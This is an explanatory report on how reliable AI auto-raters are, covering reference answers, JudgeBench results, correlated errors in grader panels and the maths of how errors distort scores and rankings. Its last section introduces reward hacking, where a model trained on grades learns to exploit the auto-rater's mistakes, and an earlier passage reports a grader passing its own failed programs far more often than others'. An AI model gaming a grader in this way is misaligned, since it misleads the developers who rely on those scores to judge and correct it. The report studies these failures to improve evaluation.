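A reference solution helps a grader only if it is correct. GPT-4 wrote the references that MT-Bench supplies for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. For a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), GPT-4 made a sign error and gave an area of 0. The correct area is 3, so a grader that relied on this reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

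Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with answers by human experts. Analysts then labelled the responses of six models as correct or incorrect. The table shows how well three auto-raters agreed with the analysts, where 1 is perfect agreement. It separates the questions each auto-rater had answered correctly itself from those it got wrong.

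| Grader | Reference in the prompt | Grader knew the answer | Grader did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own answer | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human-written | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | None | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | Its own answer | 0.47 | 0.12 |
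| Phi-4 | Human-written | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The drop in the last column probably occurs mainly because the grader lacks the correct answer, rather than because answers to hard questions are hard to grade, since a human-written reference restores most or all of the agreement. The analysts had the same references, which may have raised agreement a little. The grader's own answer is a poor substitute because it is wrong on exactly the questions where the grader needs help. A good reference can also make up for a weaker grader. Qwen 2.5 7B with high-quality references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones.

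### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a harder test of whether graders can recognise a correct answer. They took questions with known answers from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one from each. A second model helped remove answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their format. This left 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

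Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, a grader can't choose between them by recognising a model's style or favouring its own work. The selection also makes the pairs hard, at least for GPT-4o, since the wrong answers are mistakes it made itself.

As a grader, GPT-4o scored 50.86% with a simple prompt and 56.57% with one that had it write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues call this barely better than guessing, which somewhat understates its performance because their scoring is strict. A grader sees each pair in both orders and usually earns no credit if its verdicts conflict. One that guessed afresh each time would score about 25%, while one that guessed once per pair and kept that answer would score 50%.

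Scores have risen steeply since then. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 graders on the same pairs in September 2026, and Subramanian tested others in the autumn. The three studies use different counting methods, so small gaps between their rows mean little.

| Grader | Accuracy | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Right in both orders | Tan and colleagues |
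| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | Right in both orders | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | Right in one order | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | Right in one order | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | Right in one order | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | Right on average over both orders | Subramanian |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | Right on average over both orders | Subramanian |

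The rise from 71.7% to 93.1% within one study shows that the improvement is real. Changes in how graders react to length and tone probably explain little of it, because the two answers in a pair have much the same style. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote all the answers, so the results show that Opus 5.5 can spot a much weaker model's mistakes on questions that Opus can probably solve. They provide little evidence about whether it can spot its own mistakes or those of a better model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a grader on the GPT-4o pairs, but 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers.

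### Is checking easier than solving?

Tan and colleagues also had several models solve the JudgeBench questions directly. Overall, the models graded about as well as they solved. This counts against the view that checking is easier than solving, because a grader only has to choose between two answers. These averages combine very different results for maths and coding.

| Model | Solves maths | Grades maths | Solves coding | Grades coding |
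|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

An error in a maths solution may be visible in a single line. But a grader that can't run a program has to check whether it works by tracing what it does on inputs that don't appear in the answer. These models were better at writing working programs than at recognising them.

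*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more favourable to checking. Three models wrote solutions to very hard maths problems, and each then checked its own solutions step by step. On nearly all problems, the models checked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low standard, however, because a grader that passed every step would get the same figure for both. A higher figure for checking means only that the model flagged more wrong steps than right ones.

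In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied when checking works. They had 15 models, none newer than 2025, solve problems in maths, knowledge and reasoning and grade each other's answers without a reference answer. Problem difficulty mainly affected sensitivity. Graders recognised correct answers to easy problems but often rejected correct answers to hard ones, sometimes because they made a mistake while checking. The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected specificity, because strong models' errors are harder to detect.

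A grader's ability to solve problems itself mattered most at medium difficulty, where grading accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On easy problems, better solvers were hardly better graders. When problems were very easy or very hard, or when strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o helped filter out wrong answers only slightly more than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. A team therefore can't count on a stronger grader to fix grading errors when the models it grades are also strong, and the grader will save fewer human labels in that case too.

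### Giving the grader the answer

An answer key can make grading almost trivial. For *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 compared each model's answer with the official one, so it only had to recognise that answers such as "35" and "the answer is 35" are the same. GPT-5 agreed with a rule-based program on 99.31% of the 70,431 answers that the program could also mark.

A reference also helps with proofs, where the grader can't just compare final answers. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave graders a correct proof alongside each of 200 attempts at olympiad problems. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail grade 87.5% of the time, or 85.1% averaged over four runs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and cost about 100 times as much. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time.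 The expensive models were slightly better at ranking proofs by their human scores.

Without a reference, the smaller models fell behind. In the study by Naik and colleagues, the average of sensitivity and specificity ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the large ones did, but passed flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often. We would expect this from graders that accept an argument because it reads well. The two studies used different pass marks and measures, so the contrast between them is only suggestive, but Grayzel also thinks that a reference spares the grader work it would otherwise have to do.

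### Larger models, longer reasoning and training

Larger auto-raters do better, but the gains shrink as size increases. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 scored 40.9% with 8 billion parameters, 52.3% with 70 billion and 56.9% with 405 billion.

Reasoning before the verdict often helps more. o3-mini's score rose from 70.6% at low effort to 80.9% at high effort. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score from 84.4% to 93.1%, and it raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from 65.6% to 84.0%. With reasoning, the small model roughly matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning, though it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict. Reasoning helped much less on LLMBar, which tests whether graders notice which answer follows the instructions. It raised GPT-5.6's score there only from 87.8% to 89.6%, presumably because a careful reader can usually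 see whether an answer does what the user asked.

Developers can also train a model to reason about grades. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They turned ordinary prompts into grading tasks with a known correct verdict and rewarded the model for reaching it. The resulting graders, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, beat all earlier graders of the same sizes. The graders learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck their first conclusions. Such training can help a grader use its knowledge better, but the reference answers it writes can still be wrong.

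### Tools and evidence

Running code is the obvious remedy for a grader that traces programs poorly. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a grader to write a short program, run it and use the output in its verdict. This grader improved on strong reasoning graders by up to 6.4% when it scored single answers and up to 7.7% when it compared two.

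Tools do not help everywhere. On three benchmarks, You et al. compared five graders that carry out their own checks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mainly test preferences between answers, for which the grader may have little to look up. A better test would use cases decided by a fact outside the prompt, such as the current dosage advice for a drug.

For many products, the missing evidence is a document that the team already has. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much the source matters by running the same grader with and without it. In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't give the cost. Without the passages, the grader approved this careful-sounding answer three times. When given the passages, it noted that one of them included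 a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Their clearest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had checked against documents. They tested three graders, the most expensive of which cost more than ten times as much as the cheapest. The mean of sensitivity and specificity was between 56.5% and 58.7% for graders without the documents, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The best grader without the documents had a Youden's J of 0.17 and the worst with them had 0.55, because even a very capable grader cannot see that an answer contradicts a passage it has never read.

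The grader does not need the whole source. When it checked answers based on retrieved passages, it found 98% of the errors that the full source had revealed using only the most relevant 11% of the text. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document did much more harm, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

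On news summaries, the grader was no better with a correct reference summary alone than with neither the summary nor the source article. Giving it the article increased the share of its complaints that were justified, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The grader probably treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

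Most of the numerical predictions from Kumar and colleagues' theory failed, and some of their results rely on another model to match complaints to known errors. The LLM-AggreFact figures don't rely on such a model because they come from comparing verdicts directly with human labels.

### Typed decision models against reasoning graders

Typed decision models, which return probabilities without written reasoning, show most clearly when grading takes more than reading. Li and colleagues compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per grade. They pooled 9,350 judgments from four benchmarks and sorted them by skill.

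| What the grader has to judge | Jev's accuracy minus GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|
| Quality of a chat answer | +2.2 points |
| Refusal of a harmful request | +2.0 points |
| Whether the given evidence supports an answer | −1.1 points |
| Expert knowledge | −7.0 points |
| Code | −12.9 points |
| Maths | −14.3 points |
| Logic puzzles | −27.6 points |

Jev's two small leads could be due to chance. The pattern also appears within a single skill. Both graders were right at least 99% of the time when comparing a correct program with one whose bug was visible in the text. On contest problems, where the grader has to trace what the program does, Jev was 21.4 points behind.

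Faulty labels do not explain the gap between Jev and GPT-6. On JudgeBench, where Jev scored 78.6%, the two graders disagreed on 69 pairs. A member of the team reviewed those pairs without knowing which grader had given which verdict, and sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one, but could not decide on the other 11. As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the gap was in items of medium difficulty. The two graders did equally well on items that every other language model got right and equally badly on items that most got wrong.

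Jev also relied more than GPT-6 on how an answer was written. When two answers had the same style, Jev chose the correct one 85.4% of the time, but only 76.6% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. This supports the view that a grader that can't verify an answer judges it at least partly by its writing.

Newer decision models have narrowed the gap. The 14 that Subramanian tested scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench, and the most accurate one matched GPT-5.6 running without reasoning. When the prompt included a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to the best reasoning graders.

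A comparison of two models of the same size suggests that the lack of reasoning is the main weakness. On four of five benchmarks, Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning was about as accurate as Kev-4B, a decision model built on the same base. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 15.7 points higher than Kev-4B on JudgeBench, even though Kev-4B answered a checklist of questions about each response.

Jev's probabilities often show which verdicts need a stronger grader. Across three benchmarks, Jev and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate when Jev gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, but GPT-6 was 7 points more accurate on the other items. Li and colleagues therefore tried using Jev's verdicts in the confident cases and sending the rest to GPT-6. On two new sets of correctness questions, this was as accurate as using GPT-6 alone, but GPT-6 still had to grade 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter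 of GPT-6's cost.

Graders' confidence is not a reliable guide to their accuracy when none of them has the evidence to check an answer. Li and colleagues had Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 look for false statements in 200 general answers without a source or reference. The three agreed with the human labels only 53.5% to 56.0% of the time, yet gave their verdicts average probabilities of 0.91 to 0.96. Some of the labels may be wrong, as others from the same collection were, but a team that sent only low-confidence verdicts for a second check would have accepted most of these verdicts.

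## Do the errors cancel out over many answers or many graders?

An auto-rater that is wrong about one answer in ten fails some good answers and passes some bad ones. These mistakes cancel out in an average only if the two kinds happen to be equally common, and grading more answers does not bring them closer to balance. Adding graders can help, but only if they make different mistakes.

### The expected score

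The score an auto-rater reports depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and x, the share of answers that are truly correct:

expected score = x × sensitivity + (1 − x) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Per 100 answers, it gives these results:

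| Truly correct | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers passed | Reported score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 60 | +10 |
| 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 0 |
| 90 | 81 | 3 | 84 | −6 |

The mistakes cancel at a true rate of 75% because the grader then fails 7.5 good answers and passes 7.5 bad ones per 100 answers. In general, they cancel when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). Models below that rate get a score that is too high, and models above it get one that is too low. If a team's model was right 75% of the time, the automatic and human scores would match, and the team might conclude that the auto-rater was accurate even though 15% of its grades were wrong.

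Grading more answers reduces only the noise. For the model that is right half of the time, the 95% interval, which shows how far chance could plausibly have moved the score, narrows around 60%:

| Answers graded | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 10,000 | 59.0% to 61.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.9% to 60.1% |

With 100 answers, the interval would include the true rate of 50% in a little under half of such tests. With 10,000 answers, the interval is much narrower and would almost never include it. The larger test looks more trustworthy, but its estimate is no closer to the true rate.

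### Rare failures

Small error rates distort a count most when the thing being counted is rare, as harmful answers usually are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs from a model that seems safe are in many cases rare but would still occur at the scale of a deployed product. Measuring such rates directly takes far more outputs than people could read.

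Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and that an auto-rater classifies 95% of harmful answers and 98% of harmless ones correctly. In a million answers, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

The auto-rater flags 2.09% of answers as harmful, about 21 times the true rate of 0.1%. Fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. Yet the agreement rate is 98% and Youden's J is 0.93, which would be excellent on most grading tasks.

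Changes in the true rate are also hard to see. If a developer halved the number of harmful answers, the flags would fall only from 20,930 to 20,465. If specificity slipped from 98% to 97.9%, perhaps after an update to the auto-rater, the flags would rise by 999, slightly more than if the number of harmful answers had doubled.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1%, an auto-rater that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content will produce about as many false flags as true ones. Missed violations matter much less, since missing 10% of them lowers the estimate by only 10%.

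The team therefore tunes its prompts to keep false flags as low as possible while still catching enough violations. It doesn't trust a sudden rise until it has relabelled the same items and specialists have checked the most influential ones. Most of the false flags are borderline content, so Pinterest can still learn something about what users see from an inflated figure. But in a safety test, an inflated figure could lead a developer to reject a safe model or overlook a real improvement.

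### How a ranking can flip

Errors matter less for comparisons if they are the same for every model. As long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same and J is above zero, a better model has a higher expected score. The order can reverse when the auto-rater makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose it grades 100 answers from each of two:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 80 | 75 |
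| Correct answers it fails | 10 | 0 |
| Incorrect answers it passes | 0 | 10 |
| Reported as correct | 70 | 85 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |

Model A is five points better, but the auto-rater puts it 15 points behind. The agreement rate does not reveal this error, because it is 90% for both models.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If an auto-rater agrees with ground truth on a share r of a model's answers, its score for that model can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. It may underrate one model and overrate another by that amount, so only true gaps larger than 2(1 − r) are sure to be ranked correctly. At 90% agreement, that means gaps of more than 20 points. The best models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing the right order for two models that are two points apart would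 require more than 99% agreement on each.

This is a worst case, because an auto-rater is unlikely to make only one kind of mistake on one model and only the opposite kind on its rival. In the EuroExec study of business problems, the auto-rater ranked all six models in the same order as the experts did, though it exaggerated the gaps between them. But an auto-rater's error rate can differ greatly depending on which model it is grading. As a grader, GPT-5 passed 38% of the failed tests in its own programs and 1.9% of those in unrelated models' programs.

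Dorner and colleagues also prove that a grader weaker than all the models it grades can rank them in exactly the reverse order. Suppose a grader answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right and 20 more. On the other 30 questions, the grader's own answer is wrong, so it fails every right answer and passes every wrong one. Model A therefore receives 70 + 20 = 90 points and model B receives 70 + 10 = 80, although their true scores are 80 and 90.

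To see how close real models come to this, Dorner and colleagues used language models' answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. GPT-4, whose answers were 84% correct, graded Claude Sonnet and several imaginary models that the team made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. Llama 3 70B, whose answers were 79% correct, graded the top ten models on a public MMLU leaderboard from July 2024. Both graders heavily distorted the true ranking, although Llama did not fully reverse it.

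Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they used various models' answers as the answer key. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

These experiments probably make auto-raters look worse than they are in practice, because the graders never read the reasoning behind the answers. A grader that sees a full solution can sometimes recognize that it is right, even if the grader would have answered differently. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o was better at grading maths solutions than at solving the problems itself. But when an answer comes with little reasoning, or the grader can't follow the reasoning, it may have only its own answer to judge by.

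The same problem arises when a study compares two prompts instead of two models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined a study in which six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. A follow-up message then either asked the model to reconsider or expressed confidence in its knowledge. In the automatic scores, the rate of invented claims was 9.3 percentage points higher with the confident message. When a different model regraded the same 300 pairs of responses, the difference fell to 2.3 points and could have been due to chance.

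The automatic scorer had agreed with that second grader on 92% of a separate balanced sample. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one type of prompt (38 responses) to 33.3% for another (21 responses). With so few responses, the true range could be much narrower. The paired comparison is stronger evidence, though neither grader was a person. Crayton recommends checking the scorer on the exact comparison a study will report, because high overall agreement does not show that the errors are equal on both sides.

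### How many votes is a panel worth?

Several graders may be able to correct each other even if one grader's errors don't cancel over many answers. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently. If three graders err independently and are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such graders, the majority is right 98.0% of the time.

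Independence is the difficult condition to meet. Researchers measure it with the correlation between two graders' errors. This is 0 when one grader's mistakes provide no information about the other's, and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same items. If every pair among n graders has the same correlation, the panel is worth

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as steady as that of the correlated panel.

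| Correlation | 3 graders | 9 graders | 100 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The number of effective votes from a group of graders can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation between their errors, however many graders a team adds. At a correlation of 0.6, nine graders count as about 1.6 votes, and a hundred count as only slightly more.

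The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often three or more graders are wrong together, as well as on the number of effective votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves, for a standard model of correlated voters, that a majority of three becomes steadily less accurate as the correlation rises, until it is no better than one voter. In a test on trading signals rather than grading, the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

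Correlation also makes a second auto-rater less effective at screening out the first one's false flags in a safety test. In the earlier example, a second grader with the same error rates but independent mistakes would cut the 19,980 false flags to about 400. If the two graders' false flags had a correlation of 0.4, about 8,200 would remain.

### The 2024 case for juries

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues made the best-known case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Most evaluations then relied on GPT-4 alone. The team replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R, which is made by the team's own company, Cohere. On three sets of factual questions, the graders had a reference answer, and the researchers used kappa to measure how well they agreed with human graders. On a set of chatbot prompts, the researchers used Kendall's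 tau to compare each grader's ranking of models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes.

| Grader | Natural Questions (κ) | TriviaQA (κ) | HotpotQA (κ) | Chatbot ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Command R | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Panel of three | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

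The panel beat GPT-4 on every measure and cost less than a seventh as much. Its errors also varied less from model to model. On questions that required several searches, the gap between its scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, which was lower than for any single grader (GPT-3.5's was 6.1). One reason may be that a panel limits self-preference. On one of the datasets, each grader scored its own answers most generously, but in a panel of three it has only one vote.

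On the factual questions, the panel was barely better than its own best member, and on HotpotQA it was very slightly worse. Much of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. An instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.63 to 0.73, about the same as GPT-3.5's. The panel's advantage in ranking chatbots is clearer, but it is based on a small number of models.

### Later measurements of shared mistakes

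Kim and colleagues tested the assumption that models from different companies make different mistakes. They collected 71 models' answers to the MMLU questions, which each have three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions with more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or of similar size made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a team that replaces weak graders with strong ones may end up with a panel whose errors are less independent.

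*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this directly for graders. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged 1,000 items from four datasets. In three of the datasets, the models judged how sentences relate to each other, and the ground truth was the majority vote of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they judged which of two answers was better.

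| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. All nine graders agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the graders' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. A team that sends only disputed items to human reviewers would never see these mistakes.

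Attempts to make the panel more independent mostly failed. Changing the wording and settings hardly changed the number of effective votes on MNLI, and asking the models to reason first lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. Weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy, or using a standard algorithm that estimates each grader's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Choosing graders from different companies was not enough either, since the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

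Some of this correlation may come from the ground-truth labels rather than the graders. If an item's label is wrong or debatable, good graders will seem to make the same mistake. The language items are often ambiguous, and people's errors on them are also correlated, so panels of ten human labels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But ambiguity does not explain most of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

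Graders with very different designs also share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three language models had judged the items behind 84 of the most confident errors by Jev, the typed decision model. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. They also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors of a second typed decision model, Perplexity Decider. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where human raters disagreed, so some may be defensible answers. Still, no panel that used its graders' middle verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member. Sending only the cheap model's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, because the language models mostly made errors on the same items.

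In the October 2026 rerun of the CALM bias tests, Lukassen and colleagues estimated how likely each altered prompt was to change a grader's verdict, separately for typed decision models and the language models of 2026. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95, so the prompts that mislead one kind of grader also tend to mislead the other.

This figure describes prompts rather than individual verdicts, so it should not go into the formula for effective votes. The overlap between individual graders was much smaller. When a grader of one kind changed its verdict, a grader of the other kind also changed its verdict 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first grader kept its verdict. Two typed decision models overlapped about as much, at 26% and 10%, so mixing the two kinds adds little independence on these tests. Some of the shared changes may be correct, though, because CALM's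 emotional rewrites may have made the answers worse.

### When a panel does help

A panel can still be useful when a team doesn't know which grader is best. In Kohli's study, the best single grader matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but finding it required ground truth. A team without human labels might pick the worst of the nine graders.

Panels also do better when their members have different weaknesses. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single combination. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. In *SLMJury* (2026), by contrast, the best panel of three strong small graders was only 0.06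 points more accurate than the best single grader, and no debate between graders was more accurate than its strongest participant.

Taking a majority vote makes grading less accurate when most of the graders share the same bias. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check feedback on programs written by high-school students. Most recognised more than 96% of valid comments but fewer than 25% of invalid ones, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Because most of the graders were more likely to pass an invalid comment than to reject it, Condorcet's argument implies that voting makes the error more likely.

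The team did better by rejecting a comment whenever at least four of the 14 graders objected. For six models with human labels, they compared the share of valid comments that each method reported with the true share:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four graders, after the same repair | 2.8 points |

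Most of the first majority vote's error came from verdicts in an unreadable format, so a team should check for those before it attributes the error to the graders.

The veto's error is low partly because its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel, as they can in the expected-score formula. It passed 95.5% of valid comments but caught only 30.9% of invalid ones. At those rates, the mistakes cancel when about 94% of comments are valid, and the true share was between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of the six models. If only half of a model's comments were valid and the rates stayed the same, the panel's estimate would be 82%. The team also needed human labels to choose four as the threshold, so a new task would require new labels.

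These results suggest choosing graders that make different mistakes rather than adding more graders. A team can estimate the correlations between graders from a few hundred labelled items, and Kohli found that the number of effective votes stabilized with about 200. Cutting the correlation between nine graders from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5, a larger gain than any number of extra graders could provide at the original correlation.

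### One grader, many benchmarks

Benchmarks that share a grader also share its biases, so their results are not fully independent. Suppose ten benchmarks use the same auto-rater, which overrates a certain model by three points on each. If chance moves each result by about two points, averaging the ten reduces the noise to about 0.6 points, but the three-point error stays. The model could lead on all ten benchmarks because of this shared error, even though the results look like repeated confirmation that it is better.

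Verga and colleagues found that rankings on Natural Questions changed drastically depending on which model graded the answers. If every benchmark had used the same grader, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

Using a different grader for each benchmark helps, but the graders' shared mistakes limit the benefit. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar case in hiring, where 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked them independently and at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, but the employers' decisions were clearly far from independent.

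Shared errors can also affect the benchmarks that teams use to choose an auto-rater. Kohli avoided the benchmark RewardBench 2 because some of the answers it counts as correct come from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. Where that consensus is wrong, a grader from either model family could score well by making the same mistake, while a grader that avoided the mistake would lose points.

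## What happens when models are trained to please an auto-rater?

An auto-rater's errors distort the results when a team uses it only to measure a model, but they don't affect the model itself. Training on the grades changes the model in whatever ways raise them. Some of those changes improve its answers, while others only exploit the auto-rater's mistakes. Researchers call exploiting these mistakes reward hacking. Over-optimisation is training past the point where higher grades still mean better answers.

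### From a grade to a training signal

The simplest way to use a grade is best-of-n selection. The model writes n answers to the same question, and the auto-rater picks the one with the highest score. A developer can show that answer to the user or train the model to write more answers like it.

Auto-raters also label preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. A developer can train a reward model to predict these choices, or train the chatbot directly to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

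For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on rubric scores. The auto-rater marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a medical reply gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. A reply with the drug and the advice but no dose earns 7/10 = 0.7. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question and compares each with the rest:

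advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four replies score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely, and repeats this over thousands of questions.

### What selection does to errors

All three methods favour answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the auto-rater overrates it. Suppose the score is the answer's quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The standard deviation of the score is then √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 16 answers scores about 1.97 above average. Quality accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% of the variance in scores, so it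 contributes on average 80% of that gain, or 1.58. The auto-rater's error contributes the other 0.39.

The last column of the table adds a rare flaw: one answer in 1,000, whatever its quality, triggers an error worth 10 extra points.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
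| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.22 |

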